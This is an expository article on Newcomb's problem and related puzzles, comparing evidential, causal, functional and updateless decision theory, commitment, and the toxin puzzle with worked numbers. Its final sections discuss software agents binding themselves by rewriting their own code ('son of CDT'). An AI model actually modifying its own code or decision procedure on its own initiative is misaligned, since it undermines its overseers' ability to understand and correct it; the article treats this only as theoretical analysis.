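# Newcomb-like problems and commitment in sequential choice

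## Decision theories, predictors and commitment

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Competing decision theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree about Newcomb-like problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about some state of the world, or is logically connected to it, but does not cause it. Usually, a person or machine called a predictor forecast the choice earlier and brought about that state by acting on the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

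Many of these problems also involve choices at different times. An agent may benefit if a predictor expects it to do something against its interests, but when the time comes to act, doing it no longer brings any benefit. Can the agent commit itself beforehand? If it has only decided to act, does it have any reason to follow through?

### Two ways to weigh an act

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. The probabilities used as weights must depend on the act, and there are two main accounts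 of how.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent weights each state S by its probability given the act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S and A)

Here Σ means a sum over all states, u is utility, and P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. Armendt traces the principle to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. An agent that follows it picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen.

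Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent sorts the possibilities into states K that its act cannot influence, and gives each one its plain probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

This is David Lewis's 1981 version. Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Because each K already describes the causal relations, the probabilities need no special treatment. Other philosophers have formulated CDT differently, but the versions lead to the same choices in cases that meet their shared background assumptions.

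The student's choice shows how the formulas work in an ordinary case. Suppose that a pass is worth 100 to him and that studying lowers the value of either result by 10. He gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that he will pass only if he studies, 0.2 to passing either way and 0.2 to failing either way. By the causal formula, studying scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70 and not studying scores 0.2 × 100 = 20. If his choice is no clue to which hypothesis is true, his probability of passing is 0.8 given that he studies and 0.2 given that he does not, so the evidential formula gives the same scores and he should study by either formula.

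In a case where the act is a symptom, a gene causes both migraines and a taste for a certain tea, which is itself harmless. Drinking the tea adds 10 to the agent's utility, and having the migraines subtracts 100.

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Drink the tea | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Suppose also that four in five drinkers and one in five abstainers carry the gene, and that the agent knows this and thinks itself equally likely to drink or abstain. Its overall probability of having the gene is then 0.5. By the causal formula, drinking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining scores −50. The gap of 10 would remain at any probability of the gene, because drinking is better by 10 in both columns (it *dominates* abstaining). By the evidential formula, drinking scores 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70 and abstaining scores 0.2 × (−100) = −20. The evidential agent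 therefore gives up tea, although doing so prevents no harm.

Defenders of CDT take cases like this to show that an agent should aim at good outcomes, not signs of them. Defenders of EDT reply with what is usually called the tickle defence. An agent with the gene would presumably notice its own craving. The craving is already evidence of the gene, so drinking adds no further evidence and EDT also favours drinking. This reply works reasonably well for the tea case, but it is much less convincing when a predictor's forecast tracks the final choice more closely than any feeling the agent can notice beforehand.

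### Prediction without backward causation

The tea case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a smaller visible sum behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature is that an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does not cause. In the tea case, the inferior act is abstaining and the good state is not having the gene.

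A predictor can be accurate without today's choice affecting yesterday's forecast, because both can have an earlier cause. The predictor studied a person's character and habits of reasoning, and those same habits later produced the choice. Similarly, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this raises the probability that the next toss will land heads, even though neither toss influences the other.

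A predictor can forecast a deterministic program's output by running a copy of it. If the copy runs on Monday and the original receives the same input on Tuesday, their answers must match because both compute the same function. Tuesday's run has no causal effect on Monday's forecast, but the link between act and forecast is logical as well as statistical. Some theorists think that the agent should reason about that link directly. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) define in *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome.

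None of this requires a perfect predictor. In the tea-drinking figures, the prediction was right four times in five, which was enough for the two formulas to give different results.

### Acts and policies

A decision tree represents a decision made in stages. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses the standard kind, in which the agent picks the branch at each choice node, an event with known probabilities determines the branch at each chance node, and every path ends in an outcome. A policy, which Tarsney calls a strategy, specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach, including those it never will. Each policy fixes a probability for every final outcome, so the agent can compare whole policies from the first node. This comparison is *ex ante*, meaning that it is made before the relevant observations.

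Take a commuter who hears a traffic report and then picks a road. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and the back road always takes 35. The (reliable) report announces a jam on 30% of mornings. Two possible reports and two roads make four policies:

- Always taking the motorway averages 32 minutes.
- Always taking the back road averages 35.
- Taking the motorway unless the report announces a jam averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5.
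- Doing the reverse averages 42.5.

The third policy is best ex ante. Each part of it is also best when considered separately. For example, a commuter who hears "jam" and decides afresh, ignoring all plans, will still take the back road.

A result by Peter Hammond, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, explains this agreement. Hammond showed that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way can always plan to follow the path that looks best at the start. So in ordinary decision trees it hardly matters whether one evaluates acts or policies.

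That changes if a predictor forecasts how the commuter would respond to "jam" and arranges the traffic on *clear* mornings accordingly. Her travel time on those mornings then depends on how she would have responded to a report she did not hear. When she does hear "jam", the act that gets her to work soonest need not belong to the policy with the best average travel time. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything.

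### Three rules for keeping a plan

The toxin puzzle is a good test of how an agent should move through a decision tree when it can foresee that it will want to abandon its plan. Gregory Kavka published the puzzle in 1983, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses it at length. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The winner receives the money in the morning, before the time for drinking, and need not drink the toxin to keep it.

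Kavka ruled out outside help in his toxin puzzle. If we allow some and replace the billionaire with a predictor, the puzzle becomes a tree with three nodes. The prices in this version are invented.

1. In the evening the agent may hire an enforcer, for $1,000, who will make sure that it drinks.
2. At midnight the predictor, which does not err, pays $1,000,000 if it expects the agent to drink.
3. The next afternoon the agent drinks, at a cost equal to losing $10,000, or pours the toxin away. If it hired the enforcer, it has no choice here.

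By the afternoon the agent can look up its bank balance. Drinking the toxin will not change the balance, and it is not evidence about the balance either, because the agent already knows it. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should therefore pour the toxin away at the last node.

| Rule | Evening | Afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | No enforcer | Pours it away | $0 |
| Sophisticated choice | Hires the enforcer | Must drink | $989,000 |
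| Resolute choice | No enforcer | Drinks as planned | $990,000 |

A *myopic* chooser judges each choice by itself. It won't spend $1,000 in the evening on an enforcer who would only make tomorrow worse, and it won't drink in the afternoon because drinking would make it ill. The predictor foresaw this and paid nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slightly different figure, the naïve chooser, who looks ahead but assumes that every path through the tree is open. That agent plans to drink without an enforcer, changes its mind in the afternoon, and also ends up with $0.

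A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. It predicts that it would pour the toxin away if left free, so it rules out the path on which it freely drinks. The best remaining path is the one with the enforcer.

A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan of drinking and keeps to it, even though it would decide against drinking if it chose afresh in the afternoon. It ends up $1,000 better off than the sophisticated chooser. Edward McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, based an argument on this kind of difference. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), he describes an entrepreneur who charges a sophisticated agent a modest fee for a service the agent could have performed itself. However events turn out, the agent would have been better off without the fee.

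The obvious objection, which McClennen states himself, is that agents cannot choose resolutely. On this view, they can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. When the afternoon comes, they will choose afresh and end up where the myopic chooser did. If so, the enforcer's fee buys something the agent could not have had for free. There is also a conceptual worry. If the agent prefers, all things considered, to pour the toxin away, it is hard to make sense of its drinking the toxin anyway. It may do so because it cares about keeping its word, but then the value of keeping its word belongs in the payoffs, and the tree above has the wrong numbers.

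McClennen and David Gauthier answer that rationality is primarily a property of ways of deliberating. The way of deliberating that serves an agent best will sometimes require an act that, taken alone, does not serve it best, so on their view a person who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. The two objections should be treated separately. Whether an agent *can* carry out a resolution depends on how that agent works, and the answer might differ between a person and a machine. Facts about willpower cannot settle whether doing so would be *rational*, because that is a question about the standard of rational choice.

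The toxin puzzle also differs from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. In the toxin tree, the agent wants money and good health throughout. Sophisticated choice explains why Ulysses had himself tied up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his case as one where the conditions for resolute choice do not hold.

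### Binding and intending

Binding, as with the rope and the enforcer, makes a later act certain now, so the later self has nothing to decide. An intention leaves the decision open, so a worker who intends to save for retirement can still spend the money on payday. If she signs up for automatic deposits, with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice for leaving the scheme, her later self gains less by spending. This constrains her more than an intention does, but it doesn't bind her, because she can still pay the penalty and withdraw the money.

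The difference matters because people cannot form intentions at will. It seems that a person who feels sure she will pour the toxin away tomorrow cannot sincerely intend tonight to drink it, however large the prize. Binding avoids this problem because the enforcer works regardless of what she expects herself to do.

An agent can also change itself. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so the threats become pointless because nothing the robber does will make him open the safe. The drug leaves him physically free but changes how he will choose. *Commitment* here means any present step that settles a later act, whether by binding, self-modification or a plan that the agent will in fact keep.

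For human beings, most of this is a thought experiment, because nobody predicts people with nearly the required accuracy and irrationality drugs are hard to obtain. Software could actually face these situations. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent that is part of its environment may share it with copies of itself. They ask whether one of two robots with the same source code and the same experiences should act as if it controlled both. They also list trustworthy predictions of the agent among the open problems. Another party can get a trustworthy prediction of a simple program by reading its code. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that way, but anyone with a copy can simulate the situation in advance and observe what the network does. Modifying software is also routine. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an AI system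 whose later choices would depart from its earlier plans has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is inherently risky.

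## Newcomb's problem

A person stands in front of two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the second. Some time ago, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices predicted hers. It put the million in the second box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all of this. What should she do?

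Nozick first heard the problem at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts, and thought about it on and off for five years before publishing it in 1969. So many articles followed that the response became known as "Newcombmania". Nozick remarked in his paper that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but people divide about evenly over which choice it is. Philosophers call the options *one-boxing* (taking only the second box) and *two-boxing* (taking both).

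In Nozick's version, the person is almost certain that the predictor has predicted her choice correctly, but Nozick gives no figure for its accuracy. He also specifies that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects her to let a coin toss or some other random event decide. Later versions often make the first box transparent, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) does. This makes no difference, because she already knows what is in it.

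### Dominance and expected value

Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, published Nozick's restatement of the two main arguments. The dominance argument starts from the contents of the second box.

| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The predictor has already acted, so the money is either in the second box or not. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Nozick imagines that the far side of the second box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. This observer knows whether the money is there, and in either case he can see that the chooser would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick thought that adding the observer did not significantly change the decision problem.

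The expected-value argument starts from the predictor's success.

| | Predictor was right | Predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

She should take one box, because the predictor is almost certainly right whatever she does, so she will almost certainly get $1,000,000 by taking one and $1,000 by taking both.

The tables contain the same four outcomes and differ only in how they sort the possibilities, but in the second table neither act dominates. So the dominance argument depends on choosing the right columns, and everyone agrees that some columns are wrong. The student who saw no point in studying also reasoned by dominance, and he was wrong because studying changes which column he ends up in.

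One possible rule is that dominance applies only if the columns have the same probabilities given either act. Under that rule the argument for two-boxing fails, because the million is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Nozick proposed this rule and then rejected it. In the 1969 paper he settled on a different one, that dominance applies as long as the acts do not *influence* the columns, even if they are evidence about them. Most of the later dispute between EDT and CDT is about which rule is correct.

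### How accurate the predictor must be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. By the evidential formula, the two acts are worth:

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2p × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, where p is the predictor's accuracy. This holds when p is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column reached the same cut-off.

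Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the agent's unconditional probability q that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The predictor's accuracy p may affect q, but two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever q is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes at any p, including 1.

EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds 1/2 + T/(2M), where M is the large prize and T the small one. If M is $1,001 instead of $1,000,000 and T is still $1,000, the cut-off rises to 2,001/2,002, or about 0.9995, which allows only about one error in two thousand choices.

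| Accuracy | Million: one box | Million: both | $1,001: one box | $1,001: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500.50 | $1,500.50 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $600.60 | $1,400.40 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990.99 | $1,010.01 |
| 0.9999 | $999,900 | $1,100 | $1,000.90 | $1,000.10 |

At 99% accuracy, an evidential agent takes one box in the original problem and both boxes in the cheap version. If the large prize is $1,000 or less, it never takes just one box, whatever the accuracy.

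An evidential agent's choice depends on how much more probable it is that the opaque box is full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, not on the predictor's overall accuracy. For one-boxing to have the higher expected value, this difference must exceed 0.001 in the original problem and 0.999 in the $1,001 version. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes and a predictor always predicts "both". It is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box is always empty, so the difference is zero.

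The cut-offs also assume that the agent values each extra dollar equally. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in a letter to the column that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied that people who disagree about the boxes might make the same choices among ordinary gambles, in which case their utilities for money are the same and the disagreement must have another cause.

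### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best and simplest argument for one-boxing, given in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that people who take one box tend to walk away rich, people who take both tend to walk away poor, and it is better to be rich. David Lewis, a two-boxer, called this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. *Timeless Decision Theory* includes a blunt version, in which the rational chooser is the one with the million dollars.

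Two-boxers accept the facts of the problem, so they expect to leave with only $1,000, but they still think it best to take both boxes. Many letter writers took two-boxing to be an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply in 1978. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth is not evidence about what is rational. Gibbard and Harper also argued this using a version in which the agent can see into both boxes. Lewis added in 1981 that two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was no million for them to take when they chose.

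It helps to count. Take 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time about each group.

| | Faced a full box | Faced an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The one-boxer cites the last column. The two-boxer replies that this column compares people who mostly faced a full box with people who mostly faced an empty one. Among the 1,000 people who faced a full box, the two-boxers got $1,000 more than the one-boxers, as they did among the 1,000 who faced an empty box. William Bamberger, an economist, similarly complained in his letter to Gardner that the one-boxer has computed average payoffs for two groups when the question was what one individual stands to get.

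One-boxers can fairly answer that Gibbard and Harper's reply assumes what it needs to prove. The predictor rewards one-boxing, which is irrational only if CDT is correct. The predictor also does not penalise any way of thinking as such. A person who one-boxes for an arbitrary reason gets the same million as a person who one-boxes after reading Jeffrey. One-boxers argue that a fair test of rationality could hardly reward a whole class of irrational people when anyone can join that class by taking one box.

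Neither the argument from wealth nor the reply to it settles the matter for someone who is undecided. But the argument does mean that the causal theorist has to explain why an act she would be delighted to learn she had chosen is still the wrong one. James Joyce's explanation, which *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* discusses at length, is that an act has two values: its *auspiciousness*, which is how good it would be to learn that one had done it, and its *efficacy*, which is how much good it brings about. A two-boxer can admit that one-boxing is more auspicious, and that it would have been better for her to be the one-boxing type, but still hold that only efficacy counts when she chooses. Joyce thinks this is why people feel torn. Jeffrey denied that an agent can separate the two values while deliberating, because the agent "makes the news".

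*Two-boxing is irrational* makes a related complaint. Once the agent has decided to take both boxes, she believes that she will get only $1,000. The only aim she could cite to justify her choice is to get more than she *would* get if she took one box, and the paper holds that this aim is not intelligible. That seems too strong. A patient with a bad fever may take a pill that only slightly reduces it. He expects a miserable day, and his aim is to make it less miserable than it would have been without the pill. That aim is easy to understand, so one-boxers have to explain why the same kind of aim can't justify taking both boxes.

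A causal agent would willingly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast. It objects only to giving up $1,000 after the forecast has been made.

### The smoking lesion

Nozick rejected the probabilistic rule for dominance because of a case about an inherited disease. A young man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also makes them tend towards scholarly behaviour, and T did not. The young man would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing academia would be a sign that S is his father, so he picks baseball to avoid dying young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The young man's choice changes only everyone's estimate of who his father is.

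The smoking lesion is the better-known problem derived from this case. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. He was wrong about tobacco, but decision theorists kept the idea. In the usual version, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless and pleasant.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the lesion as his main example and models it with the kind of equations statisticians use for causal inference. Each variable is a function of its causes plus an error term for everything else. The lesion G depends only on its own error term. Smoking A depends on G, cancer Y depends on G and A, and utility U depends on A and Y. Under EDT, the agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among people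 who in fact do a. Under CDT, it picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if some outside intervention made people do a. To compute E(U(a)), one deletes the equation for smoking, sets A to a in the other equations, and leaves G unchanged.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A fifth of the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and half get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and none get cancer. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100.

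Half of the smokers have the lesion, so 25% of smokers get cancer. Only one non-smoker in 17 has it, so about 3% of non-smokers get cancer. The evidential values are therefore 10 − 25 = −15 for smoking and about −3 for abstaining. But if everybody were made to smoke, or everybody were made to abstain, the lesion would be as common as before, and 10% of the population would get cancer in either case. Smoking is then worth 10 − 10 = 0 and abstaining is worth −10. An agent who follows EDT in this simple way abstains, and so gives up a harmless pleasure.

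Two-boxers conclude that one-boxing is the same mistake. Nozick, more careful about this than many later writers, warned that a similar easy case is not enough to settle a hard one, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case seems harder. This applies equally to one-boxers who compare the problem to one in which the agent moves first and the predictor watches.

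### Testing the tickle defence

Whether the tickle defence rescues EDT here depends on how the lesion works. Suppose the lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving, that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers have the craving, and that among people with the craving, smoking is independent of the lesion. An agent who notices her craving should think it 50% likely that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Her evidential values are then 10 − 25 = −15 for smoking and −25 for abstaining, so she smokes, as she would under CDT.

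The defence fails if the lesion affects the choice itself as well as the craving. Suppose it weakens people's resolve at the last moment, so that among those with the craving, 90% of carriers smoke but only 50% of non-carriers do. For someone who knows she has the craving, smoking now raises the probability of the lesion from 0.5 to 0.64, and abstaining lowers it to 0.17. The evidential values become about −22 for smoking and −8 for abstaining, so EDT again favours abstaining. In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick conceded that the young man's *preference* for academia should already be as strong a sign of the gene as his choice, and that a good example would need a gene whose only sign is the decision.

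A defender of EDT can also reply that those percentages describe people whose resolve gives out, whereas the agent in the example calculates expected utilities and does whatever the calculation favours. If she knows this about herself, the statistics about weak-willed smokers are no guide to her own case, and her choice tells her nothing new. Her claim to be an exception follows from the description of the agent, though such claims are often a sign of self-deception. But the reply works only for agents with a great deal of self-knowledge, and a theory of rational choice should presumably also apply to people who can't inspect their own motives.

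The defence has less force against a predictor whose forecast tracks the final choice, which is welcome to one-boxers because an evidential agent with good self-knowledge can then smoke and still one-box. FDT also recommends smoking and one-boxing, but for a different reason. The lesion contains no copy of the agent's decision procedure and so doesn't depend on its output, whereas a predictor that models the procedure will fill the box if the output is "one box".

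### Which set-ups are possible?

All of this assumes that somebody could face Newcomb's problem, which some philosophers doubt. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and José Luis Bermúdez has challenged others to describe a single full example. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection Ahmed edited, Spencer is more hopeful and mentions monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas as possible realistic cases. In the monetary policy case, workers agree on wages after forecasting how much inflation the central bank will allow. The bank then decides how much to allow, with the forecast already built into wages.

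In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) takes up Bermúdez's challenge. He thinks philosophers have not reached agreement after 57 years of debate because they have not said concretely how the predictor works. He sets the problem in an ordinary facility. The predictor examines a participant in one room, perhaps looks up her history, and then fills the boxes. The participant then moves to a second room, where she has pencil and paper and as much time as she likes to decide.

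The ample time matters because if people did their thinking before the predictor filled the boxes, the thinking could affect the prediction, and CDT might then favour one-boxing too. For the same reason, Neal dismisses a proposal to read people's decisions from brain signals 350 to 400 milliseconds before they become aware of those decisions, since half a second is not long enough to deliberate.

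His most important condition is that nothing the participant knows about herself may change how likely she thinks it is that the predictor is right, given her choice. This includes her headache, her dislike of her decision theory course and a first inclination towards one box. To see why he needs this, suppose the predictor expects everyone who has studied philosophy to take one box, and everyone else to take both. A participant who knows this method and remembers her own education already knows what is in the second box. Her choice is no longer evidence of what the box contains, so she takes both under EDT as well as CDT. In effect, the condition rules out the tickle defence for Newcomb's problem, since the predictor has to rely on patterns that the participant cannot trace in herself.

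EDT and CDT diverge once the predictor's accuracy is slightly above 0.5005. Neal argues that present-day technology could achieve this using ordinary statistical patterns, though nobody is likely to pay for the experiment. In such an experiment, he says, it is clearly rational to take both boxes. He supports this with an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, which is meant to carry over the causal intuitions people use in everyday decisions. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma and the decision whether to vote resemble this version more than the original.

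A committed one-boxer can still defend one-boxing. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument applies just as much. But Neal's facility does remove the air of magic. When the predictor is a clerk with a regression model, few people will feel that their choice somehow affects what is already in the box. A defender of FDT might well two-box here, because a clerk who relies on such statistics is not running anything like the participant's decision procedure.

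Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. Functionalism holds that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated person would also be conscious and could not tell that she was not the real participant. If the person choosing is the simulation, her choice *causes* the prediction.

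Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and in either case cares about how much the real participant gets. One-boxing then has a 0.5 probability of putting a million in the box and a 0.5 probability of losing $1,000. By the causal formula, it is better than two-boxing by 500,000 − 500 = $499,500, and it stays better as long as the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. In the $1,001 version, it is better by only 50 cents. Neal shows that if single simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, a participant may do best to choose at random.

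On this analysis, CDT always gives the right answer, and one-boxers are right only about a case in which one-boxing causes the better outcome. But the step from simulation to one-boxing depends on assumptions that a two-boxer could reject. If simulations aren't conscious, the person in front of the boxes can be sure that she is real. If the simulated person cares only about her own winnings, it is not obvious why she should one-box to increase someone else's. Neal also excludes AI participants from the standard problem, so his claim that accurate prediction needs fantastic technology applies only to human beings.

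### Changing the act or changing the theory

Sjölander argues instead that the deadlock arises because philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying what it means for a theory to perform well. He proposes comparing the average utility that would result under each theory if education or public policy made a whole population follow it.

To make the comparison possible, he adds two variables to the usual equations, one for the agent's decision theory and one for the agent's own model of the world, which may be mistaken. He also introduces *personal decision theory*, under which agents choose the act that maximises their best estimate of *their own* utility, not the average utility in the population. He proves that this theory is optimal by his measure under certain assumptions. The difference matters if smoking causes cancer in only some people, say one in five.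 The average expected harm is then 20 against a pleasure of 10, so abstaining is better on average, but a person with good evidence that smoking would not give her cancer does better by smoking. Lewis's version of CDT arguably has this feature already, since its hypotheses are about how things depend on what this particular agent does.

His notation makes it easy to see why the two sides in Newcomb's problem talk past each other. Let A be 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and let F be 1 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The winnings are:

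U = 1,000,000 × F + 1,000 × (1 − A)

Two-boxers ask what an intervention on A would do. It would leave F unchanged, so switching from two boxes to one would cost $1,000. Sjölander's proposed measure uses an intervention on the *theory* that people follow. If the predictor bases its forecast partly on that theory, and the intervention comes before the forecast, then F changes as well, and a population that learned to one-box would be much richer. This is close to what one-boxers have in mind when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich.

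Both are proper causal questions with definite but different answers. That does not settle which one the person in front of the boxes should ask. A causal theorist will say that this person is choosing an act and can no longer choose how she was educated. Still, the equations show that "one-boxing does better" and "two-boxing does better" can both be true, as long as each side states what it is holding fixed.

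### How people divide

The public has tended to take one box. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. The letter writers were not a random sample, but most participants in early experiments also took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 17 of 19 participants did so in a 1979 study, as did 26 of 40 in a 1992 study in which the predictor was a computer program.

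These majorities may partly reflect a mistaken belief that a choice could affect the earlier prediction. In the first of two new studies described in the same paper, most participants took one box. In the second, which did more to rule out such an effect, most took both. People who reject backward causation thus seem more likely to two-box. However, they do not seem to use Joyce's reasoning, because the two-boxers in the study did not distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen.

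Unlike the early samples, professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking two boxes. The PhilPapers surveys ask them which answer they accept or lean towards. In the 2009 survey, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one and 47.4% gave some other answer, according to figures reproduced in Skeptic Ink's *biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013). *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on the 2020 survey, for which PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the official figures as 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one and 30.8% for other answers. These add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. They cover 1,071 people and leave out another 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. PhilPeople warns against reading a trend into the two surveys, because they differed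 in whom they asked and how.

Specialists are much less divided. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Perhaps the arguments for two-boxing look better the longer one studies them, or perhaps people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists. A survey of 48 people is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

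## Paying to commit in advance

On Sunday, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) learns that it will face Newcomb's two boxes on Tuesday. The predictor will examine the agent on Monday and fill the boxes that evening. Someone now offers, for a fee, to bind the agent so that on Tuesday it can take only the second box. What is the most it should pay?

The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it stays free. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, two-boxers average $11,000 and one-boxers $990,000. The binding is therefore worth $979,000, and the agent should pay any fee below that. Ordinary causal reasoning supports paying, because the binding affects what the predictor finds on Monday and therefore what goes into the box. The binding is worth something at any accuracy above 0.5005, the point at which an evidential agent starts to one-box without being bound.

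If the offer comes on Tuesday morning instead, the predictor has already filled the boxes, so the binding would gain the agent nothing and cost it $1,000. For the same reason, an agent that paid $979,000 for a binding on Sunday would pay up to $1,000 on Tuesday to get out of it. A predictor would foresee this, so the binding is worth buying only if the agent can't later buy its way out.

LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a reference page on a discussion forum, gives two similar conditions. The predictor must be able to recognise the commitment, and the agent must follow through. The page also separates *formal* commitment, such as handing over a deposit or rewriting one's code, from *effective* commitment. In a deterministic world, an agent's later act is already settled, and a predictor that knew enough about the agent could work out that act without a deposit. One-boxers tend to think that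 effective commitment is enough, and that an agent can take one box and find the million there without committing formally.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz holds that nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box, but that a rational agent may still *end up* with one box, because a bound agent has nothing left to decide on Tuesday.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the agent's willingness to pay as evidence against CDT. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. The first would take effect before the prediction and make the agent take one box. The second would take effect before the cancer spreads and make the agent give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The agent would eagerly accept the first and reject the second, so, they argue, a predictor must differ from a lesion in some way that matters to the decision. A causal theorist can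 accept this and still take both boxes, because the agent can influence the prediction before it is made but not when choosing between the boxes, and can never influence the lesion.

### An agent that rewrites itself

A program can bind itself by editing its own code. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that a causal agent would choose in advance to overwrite its source code so that it doesn't follow CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would still take both boxes if it were already facing them. People often call the program it would write "son of CDT".

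Son of CDT one-boxes with a good predictor only if the rewrite could influence the prediction. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Wednesday and will meet two predictors on Friday, each right 99% of the time. The first will study its new code on Thursday. The second studied the old code on Tuesday, worked out what the agent would turn itself into, and filled its boxes straight away. On Wednesday the agent reasons that one-boxing will cause the first predictor to put in $1 million, but would only lose it $1,000 with the second. It therefore writes a program that takes one box from the first predictor and both boxes from the second. It wins $990,000 on average from the first and $11,000 from the second.

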